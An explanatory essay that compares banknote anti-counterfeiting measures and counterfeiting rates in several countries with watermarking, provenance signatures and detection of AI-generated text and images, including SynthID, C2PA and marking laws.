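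Secrecy matters most in the last layer. A counterfeiter can buy a commercial reader and adjust a fake until it passes, just as someone with a downloadable AI detector can rewrite a text until it passes. But nobody outside a central bank can test fakes on its sorting machines. However, secret features can't protect the person who is handed the note.

Adding features to the public layer also has a drawback. The National Research Council warns that users may notice none of the features on a crowded note. Its committee wanted each new feature to make the note harder to copy and a genuine one easier to recognise, both of which Applegath & Cowper's design of about 1820 had failed to do.

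People who catch fakes often do so from a general impression. In the bureau's interviews, 29% of the cash handlers had identified a counterfeit, most often because it "looked suspicious", and next because of its feel. They used the watermark, the security strip or a starch-detecting pen to confirm their suspicion. Counterfeiters go online to share ways to defeat the pen.

### The supernote

The most serious test of these layers was the "supernote", a counterfeit $100 note printed by intaglio like the real one. Law-enforcement officials told The Washington Times (2005) that it first appeared in Manila in 1989 and that 19 versions had followed, each better than the last. On close inspection, the printing was slightly lighter than on a genuine note.

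The United States has accused North Korea of making supernotes, which North Korea denies. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service's *North Korean Counterfeiting of U.S. Currency* reported that at least $45 million in supernotes had been found. It considered North Korea's role in distributing them confirmed, but reported considerable doubt that the country could produce notes of this quality. One observer had concluded that the supernote was an illegal printing of the genuine note. If the paper and ink were also genuine, inspectors could identify the fakes only by checking their serial numbers against a record of those the government had issued.

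Sources also disagree about who could recognise a supernote. Quercioli and Smith write that banks cannot detect it. The U.S. Treasury, which had an interest in reassuring the public, found banks and exchange houses abroad "capable of detecting even the most sophisticated counterfeits", mostly by hand. The National Research Council writes that supernotes would fool most cash handlers and some machines but not the Federal Reserve or the Secret Service.

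The council's version fits the rest of the evidence best. Supernotes evidently got past many people, since intaglio counterfeits made up $3.9 million of the $4.8 million in fake dollars that the Secret Service recorded as passed outside the United States in fiscal year 2005. But investigators could tell one version from another, so the notes were far from perfect. The Secret Service's counts can't include fakes that nobody has recognised. The U.S. Treasury argues that large numbers of such notes are unlikely because money held abroad regularly passes through banks and exchange houses, but that argument depends on their checks working.

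### Replacing old notes

A new security feature protects only the notes that have it, so counterfeiters can keep copying the old design as long as people accept it. The quickest solution is to declare the old notes worthless after a certain date, but the United States has never done this.

One reason the United States doesn't recall old notes is that so much of its currency is held in other countries, about $450 billion of the $760 billion in circulation at the end of 2005. Many of the holders keep dollars because they don't trust their own currency, and a recall could destroy their trust in the dollar. When the United States introduced its Series 1990 $100 note, rumours of a recall caused such alarm in Russia that the US ambassador went on local television to deny them. Before the 1996 redesign, the US government ran an education campaign abroad that explained the new features and the promise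 not to recall old notes.

The Federal Reserve removes old designs from circulation gradually. In 1996 it set up depots at private banks in major financial centres abroad. The banks separate old designs from new ones among the dollars they buy, and send the old ones back for destruction. This avoids a panic, but old notes that people keep at home remain valid, so counterfeiters can still pass copies of them.

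Redesign seems to help people who check notes. The National Research Council cites experiments in which participants found counterfeits of the new US designs easier to detect than those of the old ones, with the biggest improvement for the $100 note. They also found inkjet fakes easier to detect than offset ones. In the studies the Council reviewed, training consistently mattered a great deal, especially for cashiers.

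### Controlling materials and equipment

Governments also try to keep counterfeiters from getting the materials and equipment they need. In 1801, Britain made it a crime to possess equipment for making the Bank of England's paper. Today, manufacturers of security paper, special inks and intaglio presses generally restrict who can buy them. Professional counterfeiters often have to commit other crimes to get these supplies, which adds to their costs and gives police more chances to catch them.

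Nobody can restrict the sale of scanners and printers in this way, so central banks have persuaded manufacturers to build in blocks against copying banknotes. Many colour copiers stop when they detect a pattern of small rings that appears on the notes of many currencies. Some image-editing programs, including Adobe Photoshop, will not process a scan of a protected note. These blocks may deter a teenager who has just had the idea of copying a $20 note, but a determined counterfeiter can find equipment or software without them.

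These blocks work before there is anything to detect. In the National Research Council's model of counterfeiting, "technology stoppers" reduce the number of fakes made, while features that people can check reduce the number that pass. The first effect is difficult to measure because nobody can count the fakes that were prevented.

### How long a redesign takes

Redesigning a note is slow. Quercioli and Smith put the interval between US redesigns at seven to ten years. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing made a new $100 note a priority for the 2007 fiscal year, and the note entered circulation in October 2013. In *Currency*, its review of 2024, the Bank of Canada says it expects a new polymer $20 note with improved security features in early 2027, with a $5 note to follow.

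A detector of AI images that went seven years without an update would be useless for most of that time. Central banks can wait that long partly because the old features still work against less capable counterfeiters, and partly because the banks can usually anticipate the next copying technology. The National Research Council first warned about copiers and scanners in 1985, twelve years before digital fakes became the majority of passed $20 counterfeits in Quercioli and Smith's figures.

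## What counterfeiting rates show

Central banks usually measure counterfeiting in parts per million (ppm). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Detected Australian counterfeits by denomination*, for example, calculates the rate by dividing the number of fakes found over the past year by the average number of genuine notes in circulation. It counts only passed counterfeits, not those that police or customs officers seized first.

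By this measure fakes are rare in all four of these currencies:

| Currency | Period | Fakes found in circulation | Fakes per million genuine notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England notes | 2025 | 200,000 | 41 |
| Canadian dollar | 2025 (provisional) | 42,175 | about 17 |
| Euro | 2025 | 444,000 | 14 |
| Australian dollar | July 2024 to June 2025 | 7,870 | 4, expected to rise to 6 |

The Canadian rate is an estimate that assumes the number of genuine notes stayed at its 2024 level. The Australian rate will rise because some fakes take months to reach the central bank.

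The euro's counterfeiting rate fell from about 18 ppm in 2024 to 14 in 2025, one of the lowest since the currency's launch, according to the European Central Bank's press release *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). The Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation* (2026) shows that fakes in Germany fell again in the first half of 2026, by 4.3% from the previous six months, to 30,007. The number of fake €100 notes rose 61%, to 5,043, but fakes of every other denomination declined.

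Britain's counterfeiting rate, by contrast, rose in 2025. The Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes* reports about 200,000 fakes that year. Bira (2026), a trade association for independent shops, reports 99,000 for 2024, the lowest in more than 30 years. The 2025 total was about twice that but still less than half of the 453,000 found in 2019.

The US figures are older. Quercioli and Smith calculated that passed counterfeits averaged 72 per million for the $20 note and 81 per million for the $100 note between 1990 and 2007. They put the American public's 2011 losses at $80 million, more than double the 2003 figure.

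### Canada's peak and recovery

Canada had one of the worst counterfeiting problems of any rich country in the early 2000s. Home computers and inkjet printers had made its multicoloured notes easy to copy, and the Bank of Canada made matters worse in 2001 by issuing new $5 and $10 notes with very few security features. Counterfeiters quickly took to them, according to the RCMP's *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007), a report by the national police force. From 1998 to 2002 people passed about 100,000 fakes a year. By 2004 the number was more than five times as high:

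| Year | Passed counterfeits | Per million genuine notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 552,700 | 470 |
| 2005 | 402,568 | 326 |
| 2006 | 287,088 | 221 |
| 2010 | 53,536 | 35 |
| 2014 | 62,418 | 36 |
| 2024 | 22,478 | 9 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 42,175 | about 17 |

The counts for 2004 to 2006 come from the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006*. The RCMP gives a higher count for 2004, about 648,000, but its rate of 470 ppm fits the Bank's count better.

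Even a few hundred fakes per million can do a lot of damage. The Bank of Canada's *Affidavit Regarding the prevalence and impact of counterfeiting in Canada* describes an operation in Windsor, Ontario, that put 70,000 fake $100 notes into circulation. At the operation's height, there were about 400 fakes for every million genuine $100 notes. Soon after the press began covering the case in 2001, about 15% of shops between Windsor and Montreal had signs up refusing $50 or $100 notes.

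In 2004 the Bank of Canada began issuing notes with a holographic stripe and other new features. It also worked with commercial banks to withdraw the older notes, and by the end of 2006 an estimated 87% of notes in active use, excluding $5 notes, were from the new series. The RCMP concluded that the new features had "eliminated the hobbyists", though professionals had found ways to copy them.

Police work also helped. One investigation in British Columbia in 2003 and 2004 involved about a fifth, by value, of all the fakes passed or seized in Canada in 2004. In Winnipeg, the supply of fakes dried up after police arrested a gang's leader in 2005. The RCMP's special counterfeiting teams can't have started the decline, because they were formed in 2006, when the rate had already fallen by about a third. Shops had also got better at checking notes, courts had become less lenient, and some criminals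 had moved to card fraud. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much of the decline the notes themselves caused.

Canada's counterfeiting rate had dropped to 35 ppm by 2010, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2020). More than 90% of the fall from the peak had happened before the country began issuing polymer notes in 2011, though those notes often get credit for the recovery. People passed more fakes in 2014 than in 2010. The number then fell by almost three-quarters in one year, climbed back to 33,732 in 2019 and dropped again during the pandemic. By 2024 the rate was 9 ppm, far below the Bank's target of 30.

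### The rise in 2025

Provisional figures in the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* (2026) show that passed counterfeits rose by 88% in 2025, from 22,478 to 42,175. Seizures tripled, from 46,988 to 143,004. The estimated rate of 17 ppm is still within the Bank's target and far below the 2004 rate.

Fake $20 and $100 notes accounted for all of the increase in passed notes. The $20 notes rose from 2,911 to 12,909 and the $100 notes from 8,495 to 18,887, while the other denominations together declined slightly. Ontario accounted for nearly three-quarters of the seized notes, so a few big raids may explain much of that total. But passed notes increased in several provinces, roughly doubling in Ontario and British Columbia and more than doubling in Quebec.

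Home printers had seemed to be replacing professional offset presses in counterfeiting. In 2015 the RCMP attributed only 65 of about 20,400 passed and seized counterfeit notes to offset presses. But in 2025 it attributed 111,077 to them, or 60% of the total. The number of inkjet counterfeits also rose almost sevenfold in a year, to 66,576.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) notes that counterfeiting of polymer notes has also increased in the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, and describes a modest increase in the threat to Australia. The Australian Border Force's *Counterfeit crackdown* (2026) reports that detections of fake currency at the border rose from 13 in the year to June 2025 to 700 in the year to June 2026. The fakes detected in the later year had a face value of A$6.1 million, about ten times the value of those found in circulation in Australia in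 2024/25.

Polymer may be losing some of its advantage as counterfeiters learn to print on it. This already happened in Australia, which began using polymer earlier. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2019) reports that the first polymer fake turned up there in 1997, but large numbers did not appear until 2010. By 2021, about 60% of Australian fakes were on polymer.

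### Seized and passed notes in the United States

Recent figures from Canada show that police seize far more counterfeit notes than people pass. In the United States, by contrast, Quercioli and Smith found that the ratio of seized to passed notes fell by 90% from 1970 to 2007, while the amount of passed counterfeit money relative to genuine money rose by 75%.

Together, the two changes imply that the total number of fakes fell relative to genuine money while the number accepted by the public rose. Suppose that for some fixed amount of genuine money, 1,000 fakes turned up in 1970, of which police seized 900 and the other 100 got into circulation. A 75% rise would bring the passed fakes to 175. Between 2000 and 2007 police seized about one note for every four passed, so they would have seized about 44. (These averages imply that the ratio of seized to passed notes fell by even more than 90%.)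 The total would have dropped from 1,000 to about 220.

Counterfeiters apparently made far less relative to the money supply but passed a much larger share of what they made. Quercioli and Smith attribute the change to cheap digital printing, which left police with fewer stockpiles to seize. The timing supports this explanation, since the ratio for $5, $10 and $20 notes fell by about 80% between 1995 and 1998, just as digital fakes became the dominant kind.

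The same explanation fits Canada, where the change went the other way. As offset printing returned, the number of counterfeit notes seized for each one passed rose from 0.24 in 2015 to 3.4 in 2025, probably because a press produces large stocks that police can find.

### What parts per million leaves out

Duncan Reid, in *PPM Gives False Sense of Security About Counterfeiting*, objects that the published counterfeiting rate includes genuine notes that nobody spends. Research by the central banks of Britain, the euro area and Australia suggests that people use only about a fifth of notes for payments. Most of the rest are held as savings at home or abroad. Counterfeiters need to spend their fakes, so the rate among notes in use may be about five times the published one. That would raise the euro's rate from 14 ppm to 70 and the Bank of England's from 41 to about 200.

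The factor of five is rough, because the Australian estimates of the share in use run from 9% to 26%, which would mean multiplying the rate by about four to eleven. But Reid is right that the rate should be higher. The same problem affects the old US figures, which divide the fakes passed inside the country by all dollars, including the large share held abroad.

When people hold more notes as savings, the counterfeiting rate can also fall faster than the number of fakes. Between 2014 and 2024, the number of passed counterfeits in Canada fell by 64%, but the rate fell by 75% because the number of genuine notes grew.

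Another correction lowers the rate, because the published figure compares a whole year's fakes with the genuine notes in circulation at any one time. The Bank of England says that most fakes leave circulation quickly, often after a single use. If the average fake lasted a month, only a twelfth of the year's total would be circulating at any moment. For the euro, that would reduce 14 ppm to about 1.2, or Reid's 70 to about 6. The Bank of England's figure for 2025, fewer than one counterfeit in 24,390 notes, is therefore not the chance that a particular note in a shop's till is fake.

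Reid also criticises published counterfeiting rates for excluding seized notes, which "physically represent the next counterfeiting threat". In 2019, for instance, British police seized 536,000 fakes, more than the number found in circulation. Many came from a gang that printed good copies of the £20 note, with an imitation of its holographic stripe. The published rate did not show how much worse counterfeiting could have been without these seizures.

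However, adding seizures to the rate could overstate how much counterfeit money would have circulated. Australian officers intercepted 550,000 fake notes at the border in 2018 and 2019, when about 30,000 a year were turning up in circulation. The intercepted notes were of poor quality, and many would have been hard to pass. Astrid Mitchell (2026), in *Surge in Australian Counterfeits from Asia*, estimates that more recent shipments could have increased the counterfeit money in circulation by 300%, but that assumes people would have accepted all of it. Publishing the seized and circulating totals separately, as Canada does, is more informative.

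No official count includes fakes that nobody has recognised, which could sit in someone's savings for years, or fakes that people recognise but don't report. About 20% of people in a Reserve Bank of Australia survey said they would keep a counterfeit or throw it away. The bank infers from this that total losses are moderately higher than recorded losses.

National averages also hide how few people may be responsible. Italian police believe that one counterfeiter in Naples produced 27% of the fake euro notes removed from circulation in 2023, according to Reid. One arrest or new printing works can therefore change a whole currency's counterfeiting rate. This may help to explain why rates differ so much within the United Kingdom, where some commercial banks issue their own notes. In 2024, UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, reported 376 fakes per million Scottish notes but 19 per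 million Northern Irish ones.

### Separating the causes in Australia

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2022) makes the most careful attempt to explain why a counterfeiting rate fell. Australia's rate dropped from 27 ppm in 2015 to 9 ppm in 2021. The bank attributes most of the decline up to 2019 to police shutting down several large counterfeiting operations. After that, counterfeiters had fewer chances to spend their notes because of the pandemic. By comparing states with longer and shorter lockdowns, the bank estimated that lockdowns reduced the number of counterfeits found by about 7%. People were also paying with cash less often, which the Bank of England also lists among the reasons Britain's rate fell after 2019.

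The Reserve Bank of Australia began issuing a second polymer series, with better security features, in 2016. After allowing for the other causes, it found that each increase of 10 percentage points in the new series' share of $50 and $100 notes also reduced the number of fakes detected by about 70 a month, or 5%. It found no such effect for the lower denominations.

The new features look far more effective when the two series are compared directly. In 2024/25 there were about 11 fakes per million notes of the old series and 0.2 per million of the new one. Both series circulate in the same country, with the same police and shoppers, so this is strong evidence that the new notes are harder to copy or pass. Replacing every old note would probably prevent less than 98% of counterfeiting, though, because counterfeiters have little reason to attempt the harder note while people still accept the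 easier one. Some would probably try if the old notes were gone.

### What the rates say about detection

In Quercioli and Smith's model, two quantities determine how many passed counterfeits appear in the statistics:

passed rate = share of circulating notes that are fake × chance of discovering each fake

A low passed rate can therefore mean that there are few fakes or that people rarely notice them.

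Suppose criminals put 1,000 new fakes into circulation every month. If people and machines find half of all circulating fakes each month, the number in circulation settles at 2,000, and they find 1,000 a month. If they find only a tenth, the number settles at 10,000, and they still find 1,000 a month. The official rate is the same in both cases, though five times as many fakes are circulating in the second.

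If detection in the second country suddenly became as good as in the first, people would find 5,000 fakes in the first month. The official rate would jump, then fall back to its old level as the backlog cleared, unless the better checks also discouraged counterfeiters.

Calculating a true positive rate requires a count of the fakes people missed, which national statistics can't include. Researchers can measure the rate by giving people a mix of notes already known to be real or fake, as in the experiments on redesigned US notes.

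Counterfeits can evidently stay scarce even where many of the people taking cash are very bad at spotting them. Sorting machines and other routine checks by the cash industry find the vast majority of fake Bank of England notes, usually after someone has accepted them. In a survey by Australia's central bank, more than half of respondents said they rarely or never check their notes. Some of the fakes that Germans accepted in early 2026 had "Movie Money" or "Prop copy" printed on them.

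## Watermarks and signatures as the digital counterpart of banknote security

Central banks watermark every genuine note, so a shopkeeper can refuse a note without a watermark. When AI companies watermark their generators' output, they mark the synthetic items instead, so an image without a watermark could be a photograph, the output of a generator that doesn't add one, or a synthetic image that has lost its watermark.

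Suppose a newspaper's picture desk receives 1,000 images, half of them AI-generated, and 60% of the AI images have a watermark. A perfect watermark detector flags 300 images. Of the 700 that remain, 200 are AI-generated, so finding no watermark lowers the chance that an image is synthetic from 50% to 29%. But people who want to deceive have a reason to choose generators that don't add watermarks. If only 10% of the AI images have a watermark, finding none lowers the chance only to 47%.

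A signature that a camera attaches to a photograph is more like a banknote's security feature, because it marks the genuine item. But most cameras don't sign their pictures, so an editor who rejected every unsigned photograph would reject most of the real ones.

| | Banknote feature | AI watermark | Camera signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it marks | The genuine note | The synthetic item | The genuine photograph |
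| What a deceiver has to do | Imitate it | Avoid or remove it | Get a misleading picture signed, or do without |
| What its absence suggests | A counterfeit | Very little | Very little, while most cameras don't sign |
| Does it survive a scan or screenshot? | No | Usually | No |

A banknote's watermark works because copies lose it, while an AI watermark works only if copies keep it. The motives for forgery also differ, because a politician embarrassed by a real photograph could gain from adding an AI watermark to it, whereas nobody gains by making a genuine banknote look counterfeit.

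### How a text watermark works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a scheme for watermarking text. Most text watermark detectors still adopt or resemble it, according to *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026). Before the model picks each token, a program combines a secret key with the token or tokens just before it. The result determines a random split of the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens. The program then adds a constant to the favoured tokens' scores, which makes the model more likely to pick one of them.

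If two words are equally likely and only one is favoured, a constant of 2 raises the favoured word's chance from 50% to 88%. If one word is almost certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the model usually writes it whether or not it is favoured. The favoured words change from one token to the next, so readers have no fixed list of suspicious words to notice.

Anyone with the key can recreate every split and count the favoured tokens, without running the language model. Someone who writes without the key should use favoured tokens only as often as chance predicts. The detector measures the excess in standard deviations:

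z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of favoured ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that the program favours. If the program favours half the vocabulary, an unmarked 200-token text would contain 100 favoured tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the detector counts 130, z is 30 ÷ 7.07, or 4.24. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high by chance.

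Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged texts that scored above 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. Their watermarked 200-token texts contained 159.5 favoured tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. The texts it missed were all in the quarter where the model had the least choice of words, often because it was reproducing memorised text.

At these error rates, rare targets are much less of a problem. If 1% of a million texts had the mark, the detector would flag about 9,840 correctly and 30 wrongly, so 99.7% of its flags would be right, compared with 16% for the hypothetical image detector with a 5% false positive rate.

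Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts. If 65% of tokens are favoured, as in the example with 130 out of 200, a 50-token text scores 2.12, which roughly one unmarked text in 60 would reach by chance. An 800-token text scores 8.49.

A watermark also avoids much of the unfairness of passive text detection. The split is random, so a student who writes plain English as a second language is no more likely to use favoured tokens than a novelist is. Repeated phrases can still skew the count. If "Obama" is favoured after "Barack", a biography that uses the name 50 times would contain 50 favoured tokens because of one random assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues solve this by counting each repeated phrase once.

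### Marking text without changing the odds

Adding a constant changes how a model writes. Suppose a model gives one word a 90% chance and another 10%. A constant of 2 lowers the more likely word's chance to about 83%, averaged over all possible splits, so the model produces the less natural word more often.

SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, avoids this in text with a method called tournament sampling, described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). In a one-round version, the program draws two candidate tokens using the model's ordinary probabilities. The secret key and the preceding tokens determine a value of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks the candidate with the higher value and breaks ties at random.

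Suppose the model is equally likely to write "happy" or "glad". Where "happy" has a value of 1 and "glad" has a value of 0, the program writes "glad" only if it draws "glad" twice, which happens 25% of the time. Elsewhere the values are reversed or equal, so over many positions each word still appears half the time. In the 90–10 example, the likelier word likewise keeps exactly its 90% share. But the chosen word has a value of 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% in text written without the key.

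The researchers generally used 30 rounds, each with its own set of values. Every round adds evidence, but less than the one before. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) shows that an earlier scheme by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also preserves the model's probabilities on average. The scheme gives each token a secret random number r between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability.

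Google tested its SynthID text watermark on live traffic to its Gemini chatbot by comparing users' ratings of about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Google then began watermarking Gemini's text routinely.

All these methods depend on the model having a real choice of words. If one token has a 99% chance, the winner of a single round has a value of 1 about 50.5% of the time. This advantage over chance is about 25 times smaller than in the "happy" and "glad" example, so the detector would need roughly 640 times as many tokens to reach the same confidence. Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledges that its text watermark is less effective on factual questions, such as "What is the capital of France?"

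Dathathri and colleagues add that larger models tend to be more certain of their next word, and that training on human ratings can reduce variety further. The narrow habits that models seem to acquire in post-training help classifiers recognise their prose but leave less room for a watermark.

Rewording also weakens the watermark. According to Google DeepMind, SynthID withstands cropping and light editing, but detection confidence can drop sharply after a thorough rewrite or a translation. *Beyond Detection* (Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov, 2026) cites an experiment in which repeated paraphrasing reduced detection of watermarked text to below 20%.

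### Marking images

For images, SynthID adds the watermark after the picture is generated. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks, an encoder that makes small changes to the image that people can't see and a decoder that later checks for them. Google trains both on images that have been compressed, cropped or otherwise altered, so that the watermark survives such edits. The encoder's changes depend on the picture, which makes it harder to copy the mark from one image to another.

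Google compared SynthID-O, the version it offers to partners, with seven other watermarks on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of alteration. It set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over the strongest alterations:

| Alterations | Marked images found by SynthID-O | Found by the best rival |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, at random strengths | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All kinds, at full strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
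| Combinations, at full strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

These are Google's own measurements, and they cover ordinary changes that users and websites make to images, not deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. Even so, they contrast sharply with Liang's test, in which passive video detectors missed almost every fake after the kind of processing that videos undergo online. A watermark's designer can choose a signal that withstands compression, whereas a passive detector has to rely on whatever traces the generator left.

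A false positive rate of 0.1% would be too high for a search engine, because it would produce a million false alarms for every billion unmarked images. Gowal and colleagues set thresholds using large collections of marked and unmarked examples, and allow the system to return no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

Old watermarks, like old banknotes, stay in circulation after a new version is issued. Google can update the decoder at any time, but images marked by an old encoder remain online, so the decoder has to keep recognising the old mark, and any weaknesses in that mark persist. A central bank, by contrast, can collect its old notes and destroy them.

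Gowal's group also considered a digital version of the Bank of England's ledger. Google could store a compact numerical description of every image it generates, and accept a watermark as authentic only if the image also matches an entry. A real photograph with a forged watermark would fail the second check. But storing the descriptions costs money, and accidental matches become more common as the database grows, so Google would have to delete old entries.

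### What SynthID covers

In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID detector to the public. The detector recognises images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that it will work with Apple's models "soon". More than 180 billion items now carry SynthID watermarks, up from 10 billion in May 2025, according to *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026).

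That is a huge number, but only part of what generators produce. The detector can't identify images from companies that haven't adopted SynthID. EBU Spotlight notes that OpenAI released a similar tool in 2026, but it covers only OpenAI's products. A person with a suspicious picture may therefore need to try several companies' tools.

In July 2026 Google's SynthID watermark helped expose a fake image of the US senator Mitch McConnell, whose stay in hospital had set off rumours about his health. The watermark survived in screenshots shared on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. The check worked because the fake was made with a generator that adds the watermark.

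Chatbots have sometimes misreported the detector's results. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini three times about a doctored photograph of a crying woman that the White House had posted. Gemini answered first that Google's AI had altered the photograph, then that it was authentic, and then that Google's AI had not made it. Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini could also mix up the results for different images in the same chat, a fault that Google fixed in July. The public website gives the result without going through a chatbot.

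Even a correctly detected watermark doesn't show that the event in a picture never happened, because photographs that someone has only edited with AI can also carry one.

### Hashes, signatures and the C2PA standard

A provenance signature can hold far more information than a watermark. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. A camera that follows it works roughly like this:

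1. The camera calculates a hash of the photograph, a short number that depends on every part of the file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same one.
2. It puts the hash in a record with other details, such as the time and the model of camera.
3. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number stored in the device.
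4. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which a certificate links to the manufacturer. The checking program also recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record.

Cropping the photograph changes its hash, so the old record no longer matches the file. Editing software that follows the standard adds a new signed record, which lists the crop and refers to the original. An AI company can use the same system to sign its generator's output, so a valid signature may identify an image as synthetic.

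Checking a digital signature doesn't depend on how realistic a forgery looks. Someone who produced a flawless imitation of a Reuters photograph still couldn't sign it as Reuters without the agency's private key. Advances in image generation don't change that, although a thief could steal the key.

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the key signed this record and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the picture shows what it appears to show. If someone displays an AI-generated explosion on a good monitor and photographs the screen, the camera signs the result like any other photograph. The record is accurate, because the camera did capture that light at that time. A camera that also measured distances could record that the scene was flat, which would make the trick harder. An editor would still have to ask who took the picture and whether anyone else saw the explosion.

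### Adoption and lost records

C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. Far fewer devices sign photographs. PhotoWorkout reports that Canon launched a signing system for newsrooms in May 2026, with Reuters as the pilot partner. The system works on two professional cameras and is available first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Google's Pixel 10 was the first phone with C2PA built in, according to daily.dev, and Google has announced signed video for the Pixel 8, 9 and 10.

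The records are also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes. A social network that shrinks a photograph to save space creates a new file, which won't have the record unless the network's engineers have arranged to keep it. Gowal and colleagues write that records are often lost by accident.

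In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real. The test was very small, with only one video, but it shows that a record can be present at upload and never reach viewers.

OpenAI now uses both methods for its images because the signed record can describe how an image was made, while SynthID's watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. If OpenAI's public checking tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive.

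### What the proofs allow

A watermark detector could work even if a generator's text had exactly the same distribution as human writing, because the detector also has the key. Averaged over all possible keys, the marked text can have the same distribution as ordinary text, but its words match the key the company used far more often than they would by chance.

In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model's output can have a watermark that nobody without the key can detect in any practical amount of computing time, even by requesting many outputs and comparing them. The model begins each answer using ordinary random numbers to choose words. Once the opening contains enough randomness that it will practically never recur, the program combines it with the key to calculate the numbers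 used to choose the remaining words. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but someone with the key can recalculate them and check that the words match. The scheme doesn't work for very short or predictable answers because they contain too little randomness.

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, an attacker can remove any watermark, even an imperceptible one, without making the output noticeably worse. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether an altered version is as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality and could eventually lead to any other good answer.

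After enough such changes, the output is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the same request. A detector that still flagged it would have to flag most good answers, including ones without a watermark, so its false positive rate would be unacceptable. The attacker doesn't need the watermark's key, or a generator as capable as the one that produced the original.

The argument's assumptions are plausible for an ordinary essay, which someone could write in countless equally good ways, but less plausible where few good versions exist or where quality is hard to judge. The theorem also doesn't establish how much work removal takes, which matters a great deal in practice. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and try to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can, which is also how central banks think about banknotes.

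Researchers have shown that rewording weakens text watermarks, and Gowal's group warns that regenerating an image with another model may remove its watermark. Indicator reported in May 2026 that websites already claimed to remove SynthID from images. Watermarks are therefore best at identifying the output of people who don't care about being identified or don't think about it. Such people make a great many images, apparently including the McConnell picture.

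### Laws that require marking

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form. According to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* (2026), the duty took effect on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's Code of Practice, completed in July, sets out how to comply. It calls for at least two layers of marking on images, video and audio, and a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens. It also notes that shorter texts are harder to mark reliably.

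The law has already led companies to mark AI-generated text. PPC Land reports that Anthropic began adding its own text watermark in August, along with C2PA records in files. OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU in October, citing the AI Act. Companies that signed the Code have until February 2, 2027, to make their detection systems work together, so for now someone with an essay of unknown origin can't check it for every company's mark in one place.

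China's labelling rules took effect on September 1, 2025. They require visible or audible labels on much AI-generated content, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms have to look for those hidden labels and tell users when they find one. The rules encourage watermarks but don't generally require them, so much of the system depends on metadata, which a screenshot removes.

California's AI Transparency Act covers generators with more than a million monthly users. It requires a hidden mark in images, video and audio, but not text, and a free public tool for detecting it. Amendments postponed the starting date from January 1 to August 2, 2026, and added duties for other companies. From 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find and may not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must give users the option to embed such data.

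California's amendments address the lost records more directly than a duty on generators can. Even if a company signs every image it makes, the signature helps a viewer only if the platform preserves it and displays the result.

### Models that anyone can modify

Marking laws are hardest to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the user then controls every step, including watermarking. When OpenAI or Google runs a generator on its own computers, the user receives only the finished output and can't skip the watermarking.

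Text watermarks such as SynthID change how the surrounding software picks each word, not the model itself, so a user who runs the model with different software gets unmarked text. SynthID also marks images in a separate step after generation. Developers can build a watermark into an image generator itself, but users who can retrain the model may be able to weaken or remove it.

Google has released its text watermark as open-source software, so the makers of open models can adopt it. But Dathathri and colleagues say it is difficult to enforce watermarking on decentralised models. Publishing the detector with the model would also let anyone test altered images until one evaded detection.

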